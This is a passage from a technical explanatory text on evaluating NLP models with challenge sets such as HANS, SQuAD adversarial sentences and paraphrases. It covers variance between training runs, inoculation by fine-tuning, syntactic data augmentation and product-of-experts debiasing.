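$$1-(1-0.053)^{10} \approx 0.42$$

For 42% of the examples, at least one paraphrase changes the model's answer, although any single paraphrase leaves it unchanged about 95% of the time. With five paraphrases per example, the 42% would fall to 24%.

This is almost exactly the 41.8% that Iyyer and colleagues report for SST with ten paraphrases, but that doesn't mean each of their paraphrases had a 5.3% chance of causing an error. Errors tend to cluster, because a borderline sentence may break under most rewordings and a clear one under none. The average error rate per paraphrase would be 4.2% if every broken example had failed on just one of its ten paraphrases, and 41.8% if every one had failed on all ten. The reported figure is compatible with any average in that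 range, and the researchers could have resolved the ambiguity by reporting the average too.

People's errors on SQuAD cluster too. If the errors were independent and each answer were either right or wrong, an F1 of 89.2 with one added sentence would fall to about 56 with the worst of five. It fell only to 79.5, partly because people tended to miss the same questions and partly because some questions had fewer than five approved sentences.

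Trying more paraphrases of each example also raises the chance that one has a wrong label. If 5% of paraphrases changed the meaning, independently of one another, about 40% of examples with ten paraphrases would have at least one that did. A worst-case score counts an example as wrong if the model misses any of its paraphrases, so a single bad label can make a correct model fail the example.

A worst-case score is still the right one to use when people will look for failures, as spammers do with a spam filter. But it is a poor estimate of how often a model will fail on ordinary rewordings.

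### Training the same network again

A score on altered examples may also depend on luck in training. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pre-trained network and made three passes through the same data. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

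All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8% on MNLI. On subject-object swaps ("The doctor visited the lawyer" → "The lawyer visited the doctor"), they scored from 0.0 to 66.2%. That range is far too wide to come from the choice of test sentences.

The table compares the 100 runs with the BERT model in the original HANS study. All the pairs are non-entailed.

| Sentence type | Original BERT | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
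| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject-object swap | 0% | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" → "The doctors saw the manager") | 25% | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Conjunction (overlap set) | 39% | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Clause after "if" or "unless" | 49% | 14% | 41% | 70% |
| Main clause beside "if" or "unless" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

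The original study's 0% on subject-object swaps was partly bad luck, since the average run scored 19% and the best scored two thirds. On passives, no run scored above 4%, so luck does not explain the original 0%. The original scores alone could not have revealed this difference. The general tendency to predict "entailment" also persisted across retraining. Every run scored at least 93% on each of the three groups of entailed pairs, and none scored above 55% on any of the three non-entailed groups.

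Scores on the swaps vary so much between runs that it is hard to compare architectures. The standard deviation between runs is 17 points, so an average over five runs has a standard error of about 7.6 points. With five runs of each architecture, the two averages would need to be about 21 points apart for us to be reasonably confident that the architectures differ. Many published comparisons use fewer runs and rely on smaller gaps.

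Changes in the training software can matter even more than the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a run. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) reports results for BERT with two training programs:

| Training program | Runs | MNLI (standard deviation) | HANS (standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 3 | 83.7% (0.04) | 54.0% (0.8) |
| Custom | 16 | 84.0% (0.2) | 69% (4) |

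BERT scores 15 points higher on HANS in the second row than in the first, with practically the same MNLI score. Anyone who had only the three runs in the first row would have wrongly concluded that BERT reliably scores about 54% on HANS. A small spread can also mean that every run failed in the same way. With the custom program, a version of BERT with 41.7 million parameters averaged 52% on HANS, and the standard deviation was only 0.4 points, presumably because every run answered "entailment" nearly all the time.

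### Choosing a model by its held-out score

Developers often train a network several times and keep the run with the best held-out score. Among the 100 BERT models, they would choose the one with 84.8% on MNLI over the one with 83.6%, though most of that difference is probably noise.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, gives a way to estimate the noise. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that get test example $i$ wrong. If errors on different examples are independent, the variance of the test score between runs is

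$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

where $n$ is the number of examples. Two random runs will differ on whether they get example $i$ right with a probability of $2\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$. On MNLI, pairs of runs gave different labels to 6.9% of the 9,815 examples on average, so the mean of $\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$ is at most 3.45%. That makes the standard deviation at most 0.19 percentage points. A hundred scores with this much noise would typically span a little under one point, and the actual span was 1.2 points. Only a small part of it is left for real differences in quality.

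Jordan tested, mainly on image classifiers, whether the runs that score best on one set of examples also score better on another. He trained the same network 60,000 times and split the test pictures into two halves. The runs in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. When he fine-tuned BERT 1,000 times on a paraphrase-detection task, the top 15% of runs on the validation set were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. BERT-large, which has about three times as many parameters, was an exception. Its runs differed in underlying quality, with an estimated standard deviation of 2.1 points.

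Real differences between runs were also much larger on data unlike the training set. Jordan estimated that the true accuracy of 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet photographs had a standard deviation of 0.03 points on similar photographs and 0.26 points on sketches. The BERT runs show the same pattern more strongly.

A run's having the best MNLI score is therefore a very weak reason to expect it to handle syntax well, and a developer who cares about syntax has to test for it separately. But if the developer then picks the run with the best HANS score, that score will tend to be too high, just as a held-out score is after tuning, and an unbiased estimate requires fresh examples.

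### Two groups among the 100 runs

Later work found some order in the variation between runs. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, took the same 100 BERT models and blended them in pairs. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the parameters of two models, a blend is

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

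A blend of two good networks may be good or useless. To measure how far the loss $\mathcal{L}$ rises along the way, they compared it with a straight line between the two models' own losses. The largest excess is the height of the barrier between the models:

$$\max_{\alpha}\Big[\mathcal{L}(\theta_\alpha) - \big(\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_A) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\big)\Big]$$

They first compared the five best and five worst models on HANS's non-entailed overlap cases. Blending two of the best models, or two of the worst, kept the loss low, but blending one of the best with one of the worst raised it. They measured this loss on ordinary MNLI examples, so the difference between the groups is detectable in in-distribution data, even though accuracy barely shows it.

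Juneja and colleagues then used a related measure to sort all the models into two clusters. Models in the larger cluster tend to do better on the overlap cases, while those in the smaller one behave more like a bag-of-words model. But models that did well on the constituent cases tended to be in the smaller cluster, so the models in the larger one haven't simply learned the skill. Juneja and colleagues describe them as having learned shortcuts that require some awareness of syntax.

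The clusters are also not sharply separated. Models near the boundary behave a little like those on the other side, and the two clusters also differ in their MNLI scores. Juneja and colleagues followed the models during training on a second task, detecting duplicate questions. Some models near the boundary moved into the better cluster, but those at the centre of the worse cluster moved further from the boundary, so longer training would probably not have brought them across.

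Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for the layers where the groups begin to differ. They took the ten best and ten worst models on the overlap cases, joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another, and measured the accuracy of the combination on MNLI. Joins in the early layers barely lowered accuracy, whichever models they combined. Joins more than three quarters of the way up lowered it significantly, but only when one model came from the best ten and the other from the worst. The models seem to build similar features at first and then use them differently. This method needs HANS, or something like it, to determine which models belong to which group.

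When runs fall into groups, an average can describe very few of them. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), networks learned to add numbers and then had to add longer ones. Runs that differed only in their seeds either succeeded or failed, so the mean fell between two peaks. Plotting all the runs, instead of reporting only their mean, would show this split.

All 100 BERT models began with the same pre-trained network, and McCoy, Min and Linzen suspect that repeating the pre-training would make them vary more. The evidence from newer language models is mixed. *PolyPythias* (2025) examined fifty pre-training runs and found that accuracy on standard benchmarks was mostly consistent between models of the same size, apart from two runs with sudden spikes in their loss. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel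 (2025) found that the predictions of models trained with different seeds diverged sharply at one stage. Larger models' predictions then slowly converged again, but smaller models' never did. Predictions matched more closely on function words, such as "the" and "of", than on content words.

This may mean that large models also vary less in how they handle syntax. But the BERT models also agreed very well on an ordinary benchmark, and that did not predict how they would behave on HANS. Repeating the experiment with a large language model would be extremely expensive, so a published score usually describes one trained model. That is enough to judge how that model behaves, but not to attribute its behaviour to its architecture or training data.

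### Prompted models

A prompted model has no fine-tuning run to repeat, but its score still varies with other factors, including the wording of the prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that this wording affected the grades language models gave. A gap between scores on the original and altered examples may therefore be partly due to the prompt if only one was used. It is safer to run both sets under several prompts and check that the gap appears under each.

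Another reason is that a language model usually samples each word at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. If the model answers question $i$ wrongly with probability $\varepsilon_i$, Jordan's formula also gives the variance of its score from one attempt to the next. Averaging over $m$ attempts at each question divides this variance by $m$.

Scores on a small test are noisy. Suppose a model always solves 20 of 30 competition problems and solves each of the other ten half the time. Its score averages 83.3%, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10 \times 0.25}/30$, or 5.3 points. A five-point drop after an edit would then be little evidence that the edit hurt the model. Averaging 16 attempts at each problem reduces the standard deviation to 1.3 points.

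Sampling also inflates counts of changed answers. If a model answers each question correctly 95% of the time, two attempts at the same question will differ in correctness 9.5% of the time. If it errs 5.3% of the time, 42% of questions will have at least one wrong answer in ten attempts, even if all ten use the original wording. Running the unaltered question as many times as the altered ones controls for this. Without that control, the small shifts after rewording in *SCHEDBench* (2026) could have been mistaken for real effects.

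The last source of variation is the program that extracts the answer from the model's text. If it looks for "yes" or "no" and the model writes a paragraph about why the sentence is odd, a correct answer may count as wrong. Altered examples could well lead to more such comments than ordinary ones, which would by itself create a gap in scores.

Very low accuracy on both labels, like GPT-3.5 Turbo's 8% and 9% on HANS, suggests this problem. Reporting unusable answers separately from wrong ones would show whether it occurred.

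### A checklist for published gaps

1. Did people confirm the labels, including those of the examples that the models failed? If the model is very accurate, even a few bad labels could account for most of its errors.
2. Did people also do the unaltered examples, under the same scoring rules? Without this, a low human score could come from careless workers or a hard task.
3. Are the results broken down by label and sentence type? An overall score can hide a lean towards one label.
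4. How many training runs are there, and how far apart are they? For a prompted model, look for the number of prompts and repeated attempts.
5. Is the score an average or a worst case, and over how many tries? Ideally the study reports both.

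## Retraining to find out why a model failed

A low score on a challenge set can have several causes even after researchers have ruled out labeling errors, scoring errors and luck in training. The training data may contain too little evidence against the shortcut, the model may be unable to learn the skill from any amount of data, or the challenge set may have some other flaw. Knowing which cause applies helps researchers choose between better data, a different model and a better test.

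Sometimes a model's design explains why it failed. Decomposable Attention has no information about word order, so no training could teach it that "The doctor thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the doctor" differ. Most networks do have this information, so researchers usually train the model on some challenge examples and test it again.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned this experiment into a standard procedure:

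1. Train a model on the original dataset and score it on both the original test and the challenge test. The difference is the gap to explain.
2. Continue training on a small number of challenge examples, and stop when the score on the original development set no longer improves.
3. Score the model on both tests again, using challenge examples it has not trained on.

They distinguish three results.

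| Challenge score | Original score | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rises to about the original level | Stays high | The original training data lacked variety |
| Hardly changes | Stays high | The model has a weakness that a little data can't fix |
| May or may not rise | Falls | The two datasets conflict, for example because their labels or artifacts differ |

Liu and colleagues applied the procedure to two models, ESIM and Decomposable Attention, using five of the stress tests that Naik and colleagues had made from MNLI. They also applied it to BiDAF and a newer network, QANet, using SQuAD passages with an added distracting sentence.

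| Challenge set | Effect on the gap | Original score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word overlap ("and true is true") | Nearly closed; 100 examples closed over 90% of it for ESIM | Stayed high |
| Negation ("and false is not true") | Nearly closed; 100 examples closed over 90% of it for ESIM | Stayed high |
| Spelling errors | Little change | Stayed high |
| Length mismatch | Little change | Stayed high |
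| Numerical reasoning | Closed, with 100 examples for ESIM and 750 for Decomposable Attention | Fell substantially |
| SQuAD with an added sentence | Over 60% closed for BiDAF with 400 examples | Fell |

The numerical result exposed a flaw in the challenge set. A network seems unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 sentence pairs, so Liu and colleagues looked for an easier way to get the answers. They found that three rules about the phrases "more than" and "less than" label 82% of the set correctly. The answer is "contradiction" if neither sentence contains one of these phrases, "neutral" if the hypothesis contains one, and "entailment" if only the premise does. A network that learned these rules would do well on the set without arithmetic, but would misapply them to ordinary MNLI pairs.

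Every altered hypothesis in the word overlap test ends in the same phrase, so a network can improve through retraining just by learning to ignore that phrase. The result shows that the original failure was superficial and easy to fix, but not that the network can now handle other hypotheses that share few words with their premises.

A gap that remains after retraining is also weaker evidence than it looks. Liu and colleagues used at most 1,000 challenge examples, and a network that learns nothing from 1,000 might still learn from 100,000. On length mismatch, ESIM's gap was only 2.5 points before retraining. The spelling result is more convincing, because a version of ESIM that also processed words letter by letter had the same trouble.

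The procedure does not work if the challenge labels are very unbalanced. In another stress test, every correct answer is "contradiction", so fine-tuning would teach a model to give that answer every time.

### A repair that worked in only one place

Jia and Liang had already found that a closed gap can be misleading. They ran the automatic steps of AddSent on SQuAD's training examples, without the crowdworkers' corrections, and trained BiDAF from scratch on both the original and altered examples. They then tested it on AddSent and on a modified version that put the distracting sentence at the start of the passage and used different fake answers.

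| Test (F1) | Ordinary training | With AddSent-like examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Modified AddSent | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The extra training closed 87% of the gap on AddSent but only 12% of the gap on the modified version. Jia and Liang suggest that BiDAF had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. Without the result on the modified version, BiDAF's original failure would have looked like a lack of varied training data that the new examples had fixed.

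They changed the position and the fake answers together, so their result doesn't separate the two effects. In *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, Chen and Tanrikulu (2024) changed only the position, by shuffling the sentences of each passage. They fine-tuned ELECTRA-small, a compact relative of BERT, on 700 randomly chosen adversarial examples. Its F1 rose from 71.0 to 81.3 when the distracting sentence came last, but only from 69.1 to 73.9 when the sentences were in random order. About half the improvement therefore depended on the position.

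Chen and Tanrikulu got better results with the 500 examples on which the model's answers had varied most during training. The F1 on shuffled passages reached 76.0, though the model lost 2.7 points on SQuAD and 2.9 on TriviaQA, another question-answering set. They conclude that the benefits do not depend on where the distracting sentence is. This is partly right, but the shuffled passages kept the same fake answers. They also don't describe setting aside any of their 1,787 adversarial examples for testing, so the scores may include examples the model had just trained on.

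### Adding HANS-like examples

McCoy and colleagues used many more examples. They generated 30,000 from the thirty HANS templates, none identical to an example in HANS, and added them to the MNLI training set, making it about 8% larger. The table shows the resulting accuracy on non-entailed pairs, where most scores had been below 10%.

| Model | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | MNLI, before → after |
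| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decomposable Attention | 26% | 74% | 100% | 72.4% → 66.0% |
| ESIM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.3% → 77.6% |
| SPINN | 90% | 100% | 100% | 67.0% → 63.9% |
| BERT | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84.1% → 84.4% |

ESIM and BERT clearly can represent the difference between the two kinds of sentence, so their original failure had another cause. Decomposable Attention still failed most of the overlap cases, as expected from its design.

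However, Decomposable Attention, which doesn't use word order, also got every non-entailed constituent case right. Words such as "unless", "probably" and "or" are enough to identify those cases. A model could therefore get a perfect score after this kind of training by learning a list of cue words, or the thirty templates themselves.

### Withholding whole sentence types

To find out whether the networks had memorised the templates, McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments. In each, they left six of the thirty sentence types out of the added data and tested the networks on those six. The table gives BERT's accuracy with ordinary MNLI training and with the other types added. Both members of each pair in the table were missing from the added data.

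| Withheld pair (non-entailed / entailed) | Non-entailed, before → after | Entailed, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepositional phrases (overlap set) | 25% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| Relative clauses (overlap set) | 18% → 84% | 99% → 100% |
| Sentence opening with "probably" / "certainly" | 8% → 84% | 100% → 96% |
| Clause after "said that" / "remembered that" | 22% → 98% | 99% → 43% |
| Clause after "if" or "unless" / "because" | 49% → 100% | 100% → 3% |
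| Main clause beside "if" or "unless" / "although" | 0% → 17% | 100% → 97% |

The first three rows are good evidence of transfer, since BERT learned to reject the non-entailed pairs and continued to accept the entailed ones. The fifth row shows why both columns are necessary. Accuracy on "if" and "unless" rose from 49 to 100%, but BERT now rejected nearly every clause after "because" as well, so it distinguished these cases less well than it had before the extra training.

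The results for passives were even worse. In one experiment, McCoy and colleagues withheld the entailed passives, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" → "The tourists supported the authors", but left the non-entailed ones in the training data. BERT's accuracy on the entailed passives fell from 100% to 0%. It had probably learned that a passive premise means "non-entailment". When they did the reverse, BERT scored 0% on the non-entailed passives. The other three networks also scored 0% in both experiments.

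McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on a set of comparisons written by Dasgupta and colleagues, which are unlike anything in HANS. An example in the same style is "The cat is not nastier than the dog", which doesn't entail "The dog is not nastier than the cat". Training with the HANS-like examples raised BERT's accuracy on short non-entailed comparisons from 28% to 73%, while its accuracy on short entailed ones stayed at 100%. On long non-entailed comparisons, accuracy rose only from 26% to 33%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training helped more with short sentences because most HANS sentences are short. The benefit therefore extended to a new construction and vocabulary, but not reliably to longer sentences.

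### Inverting a few hundred ordinary sentences

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, set out two explanations for BERT's failure on HANS. BERT may never have learned the relevant syntax during pre-training, or it may have learned the syntax but found too few examples in MNLI that would teach it to use syntax for inference. If the first explanation is right, BERT would need many examples of every construction. If the second is right, a few examples of one construction should improve performance on others too.

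They made the extra examples from MNLI's own sentences instead of the HANS templates. The program looked for a sentence with a full noun phrase as its subject and another as its object, and transformed it in one of two ways:

- **Inversion** swaps the subject and object. "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" does not entail "16 El Grecos contain this small collection."
- **Passivization** makes the sentence passive. The result is entailed if the meaning stays the same, and not entailed if the program also swaps the two noun phrases.

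In the most successful version, Min and colleagues used the original MNLI hypothesis as the new premise and its transformed version as the new hypothesis. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to the training set and fine-tuned BERT several times on each mixture. The table shows average accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs.

| Added to MNLI | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
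| Nothing | 28% | 5% | 13% |
| 101 inversions | 46% | 9% | 17% |
| 405 inversions | 71% | 25% | 23% |
| 1,215 inversions | 73% | 23% | 18% |
| 101 passivizations | 41% | 6% | 13% |
| 405 passivizations | 43% | 6% | 15% |
| 1,215 passivizations | 31% | 7% | 17% |
| 1,215 shuffled pairs with random labels | 35% | 6% | 14% |

Every model in the table scored 84% on MNLI, so a developer who checked only this ordinary test would have seen no difference between them.

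About 400 inversions, or 0.1% of the training data, had a large effect on the overlap cases. Tripling the number added little. The control in the last row had only a small effect, so the benefit didn't come from just any unusual examples. Passivization helped much less than inversion, though it reached 54% on the overlap cases with 1,215 examples that kept the original MNLI premise.

The improvement also extended beyond swapped subjects and objects. Adding 1,215 inversions to the training data raised accuracy from 33 to 83% on non-entailed relative clauses and from 41 to 89% on prepositional phrases. Min and colleagues take this as evidence that BERT already had the syntactic information and needed only a few added examples to use it. They suggest that passives may be an exception, because accuracy there rose only from 1 to 13%.

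The results on entailed pairs complicate this interpretation. Accuracy on entailed overlap cases fell from 96% to 77%, and BERT's overall HANS score rose only from 57% to 62%. On passives, the 1,215-inversion model was more likely to reject a pair when the hypothesis was entailed (33%) than when it was not (13%).

This would make sense if BERT had partly learned a new shortcut, which is to reject a hypothesis whose words are in a different order from the premise's. Every inversion fits that rule. The rule also gives the right answer on the non-entailed relative clauses and prepositional phrases that McCoy and colleagues use as examples, but the wrong one on both kinds of passive. The shortcut can't fully explain the result, because BERT still accepted two thirds of the entailed passives, in which the order changes. But some of BERT's apparent grasp of syntax may be sensitivity to word order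 alone.

Training on paraphrases has helped less. When Iyyer and colleagues added paraphrases to the training data for SST, a set of film reviews, the share of examples for which at least one paraphrase could turn a correct prediction into a wrong one fell from 41.8% to 31.4%. Training can't remove all the remaining failures, because some of the misleading paraphrases have wrong labels.

### Why pre-training helps with rare counterexamples

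If adding a few hundred examples has such a large effect, the rare counterexamples already in MNLI might matter too. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) reports 727 non-entailed pairs in MNLI whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. McCoy and colleagues counted 261, presumably because the two groups matched words differently.

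They compared networks with different amounts of pre-training. Besides MNLI and HANS, they used QQP, a set of question pairs for recognising paraphrases, and PAWS, a challenge set for the same task. PAWS contains pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT without pre-training | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
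| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

The models in the first two rows have the same architecture and were trained on the same MNLI examples, but only the pre-trained one did better than chance on HANS. Whether a dataset has enough counterexamples therefore depends on what the network has already learned.

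Tu and colleagues then removed non-entailed pairs from MNLI, beginning with those whose hypotheses shared the most words with their premises. With 6.4% of the training data removed, most of the pre-trained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples did not hurt their performance. The models had evidently relied on these non-entailed pairs and had not acquired the skill from pre-training alone. The removed pairs numbered about 25,000, far more than the 727 with complete overlap, so pairs with high but incomplete overlap probably helped as well.

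These examples also take longer to learn. Accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when the held-out score stops improving would miss most of this gain.

Pre-training didn't help with PAWS, even though QQP has 247 similar counterexamples. To find out why, Tu and colleagues fine-tuned the models directly on 11,990 examples from each challenge set. Every model quickly reached 100% on HANS but had difficulty reaching about 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 for HANS, and have deeper parse trees. Some patterns need more examples than others, so a model's failure to learn from a small sample is not good evidence of a limit in the model. The contrast also suggests that HANS is easy to learn because so few templates generated it.

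### Discounting a known shortcut during training

Another approach leaves the training data unchanged and reduces the reward for using the shortcut. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a simple "bias-only" model that can use only the shortcut. For HANS, they give it features describing which words the two sentences share. They then train the main model together with it, using a method called product of experts.

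For training example $i$, let $p_i$ be the main model's probabilities for the possible labels and $b_i$ the bias-only model's. The combined prediction multiplies them and rescales the result to add up to 1:

$$\hat p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p_i + \log b_i)$$

The loss depends on $\hat p_i$, but training changes only the main model. At test time, the main model works alone.

McCoy and colleagues' counts for MNLI illustrate the effect. When the hypothesis uses only words from the premise, the label is "entailment" in 2,158 cases and something else in 261. A bias-only model that has learned this proportion would give "entailment" a probability of 0.892 and each of the other two labels 0.054. If the main model is still untrained and gives each label 1/3, the combined probabilities are the same as the bias-only model's.

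| Correct label | Loss in ordinary training | Loss with the product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment | $-\ln(1/3) = 1.10$ | $-\ln 0.892 = 0.11$ |
| Neutral | $-\ln(1/3) = 1.10$ | $-\ln 0.054 = 2.92$ |

An example that fits the shortcut now contributes little to the main model's training, while an exception has a large loss. To give "neutral" a combined probability of even 0.5, the main model would have to raise its own probability for that label to about 0.90.

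The total effect is easiest to calculate from the main model's raw score for "entailment". Each entailed example pushes this score up by 1 minus the combined probability of entailment, and each exception pushes it down by that probability. In ordinary training, the 2,158 entailed examples push up by about 1,439 in total and the 261 exceptions push down by 87, so the model learns the shortcut. With the product, the two totals are

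$$2158 \times (1-0.892) \approx 233 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 261 \times 0.892 \approx 233$$

They cancel, so the model can't reduce the loss by favouring "entailment" whenever the words overlap. It can do so only by finding something else that distinguishes the exceptions.

The method assumes that the shortcut and the rest of the example are independent once the label is known. Clark and colleagues built an artificial dataset that breaks this assumption, in which a marker shows when the shortcut is unreliable. In those cases, the main model learned to compensate for the bias-only model and gave the label suggested by the shortcut a probability of 22.5%, when the right value was 33%. They therefore tried a version that learns how much to trust the bias-only model on each example, and it gave that label a probability of 34.5%.

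Min and colleagues collected published HANS scores for several such methods, all based on BERT. The two most relevant are Mahabadi and Henderson's product of experts and a version by Clark and colleagues. The latter learns how much weight to give the bias-only model, and a penalty keeps that weight from becoming negligible.

| Training | HANS overall | Non-entailed: overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent | Entailed (range) |
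| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 57% | 28% | 5% | 13% | 96–99% |
| Product of experts | 67% | 62% | 19% | 30% | 94–98% |
| Learned trust, with penalty | 69% | 77% | 45% | 60% | 68–84% |

The product of experts improved results on all three shortcuts with almost no loss of accuracy on entailed pairs. The other method rejected more pairs, both entailed and non-entailed. Clark and colleagues chose the strength of its penalty by checking the test set, so its scores are probably somewhat too high. Their best gain on SQuAD with distracting sentences was 9 points.

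The approach's main weakness is that someone has to know the shortcut in advance. Clark and colleagues could build a bias-only model from shared words because earlier work had shown that word overlap was a problem. If the bias-only model can't express a shortcut, the main model gains as much from using it as it did before.

Clues in the hypothesis alone are easier to target, because a classifier that sees only the hypothesis can find them without anyone listing them first. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) trained a network on SNLI while penalising it when such a classifier could predict the label from the network's representation of the hypothesis. Accuracy rose on 9 of 12 other test sets, mostly by less than two points, and fell slightly on SNLI. They chose the settings separately for each test set using its development data, which would not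 be possible with an unknown dataset.

Such gains are hard to verify, as a recent attempt shows. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) reports that SNLI accuracy barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.1%, while agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.0%. The method gives each example less weight the more confident the hypothesis-only model is, whether that model is right or wrong, rather than multiplying probabilities as its name suggests. It therefore reduces the weight of some of the most useful examples, those the hypothesis-only model gets confidently wrong.

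Mathew also gives inconsistent figures for the hypothesis-only model's accuracy, 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in another. If it were 57.7%, both models would be right on at least 46.8% of the examples, so their agreement could not be as low as 45.0%. With the lower figure, the drop in agreement is possible and fairly large, since even a perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model 45.8% of the time. On 150 examples with negation and high overlap, the model scored 82.7% with the new training and 78.9% with ordinary training, a difference of about six examples.

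### Fine-tuning large language models

Developers of large language models also fine-tune them on examples of good answers or on comparisons between better and worse ones. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) tested several of these methods on three Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using data with a misleading pattern in 10% or 90% of cases. On one instruction-following task, a method that learns from comparisons averaged 40.1% accuracy when 10% of cases had the pattern and 37.1% when 90% did. The drop was small but occurred in all three models. On a harder task, fine-tuning on example answers scored zero at both percentages, so the misleading pattern cannot have been the main problem there.

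When outside researchers can't retrain a model, the nearest substitute is to put challenge examples in the prompt, as Mirzadeh and colleagues did with arithmetic problems containing irrelevant statements. If the examples don't help, the model might still be able to learn from more of them, just as it might if fine-tuning on a small sample failed.

### Testing a repair

Fresh examples from the same templates are a poor test of a repair, because a model that has memorised the templates will pass. A better test includes the following:

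1. **Withhold whole constructions.** The test should use sentence types that never appeared in the added training data, and some should resemble the training types but have the opposite label. This is how McCoy and colleagues discovered the failure on passives.
2. **Change the incidental features.** If every added example has the distracting sentence at the end, move it. Vary the fake answers, vocabulary and sentence length as well.
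3. **Score both labels before and after.** Otherwise, a general tendency to answer "non-entailment" will look like an improvement.
4. **Add a control.** Retrain the same model with an equal number of uninformative examples, such as Min and colleagues' shuffled pairs, and repeat both kinds of training several times.
5. **Repeat the original test.** A repair that lowers the ordinary score may have replaced one shortcut with another.

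For example, someone who had trained BERT on inverted sentences could test it on it-clefts. The premise "It was the judge who the doctor thanked" entails the hypothesis "The doctor thanked the judge", but "It was the judge who thanked the doctor" does not. Both premises contain all the hypothesis's words in a different order. A model that labels every hypothesis with overlapping words as entailed would therefore get exactly half of these pairs right, and so would a model that labels every reordered hypothesis as not entailed.

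## What a gap between two scores shows about understanding

In the original HANS study, BERT labelled 84% of MNLI's test pairs correctly but wrongly accepted every pair in which the subject and object had swapped places. Most people who see those two numbers conclude that the 84% overstated BERT's ability. Two scores are far too little evidence for the larger conclusions some people draw, that held-out scores are worthless or that neural networks don't understand language.

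### The case for overstated ability

People care about MNLI scores because they take them to measure skill at working out what follows from a sentence. McCoy and colleagues argue that the scores are poor evidence of that skill, because a model using the overlap shortcut would score nearly the same, and all four of their networks behaved on HANS as such a model would.

In *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (2020), Linzen, one of the three researchers behind HANS, extends the argument to the usual method of testing networks. He describes this method as pre-training a network on any amount of text, fine-tuning it on a dataset and testing it on other examples from the same dataset. A network can score well on such a test by learning annotation artifacts like the link between "not" and contradiction, even though "The man is awake" entails "The man is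 not sleeping". He concludes that these tests favour models that capture the statistical patterns of one dataset over models that generalise as people do.

He also objects to the amount of text these networks need. He estimates that a person encounters fewer than 100 million words before adulthood, while T5, the network with the best score on a popular collection of language tasks in 2020, trained on about 130 billion. Later models do better on HANS, but that doesn't answer this objection, because developers have generally trained them on even more text.

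The argument is weaker as a claim about what networks can learn. Linzen acknowledges that BERT's sensitivity to word order varied widely between training runs and improved when researchers added suitable training examples. He infers that BERT had no strong tendency either to use word order or to ignore it. The gap therefore reflects the combination of BERT and MNLI, and BERT might have done much better with other training data.

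### How well SQuAD scores predict other scores

If held-out scores mostly reflected the quirks of one dataset, they would predict scores on other data poorly. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, using over 100 models submitted to SQuAD's public ranking. They followed SQuAD's original procedure to write four new test sets, with passages from other Wikipedia articles, the *New York Times*, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. They also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500 with feedback.

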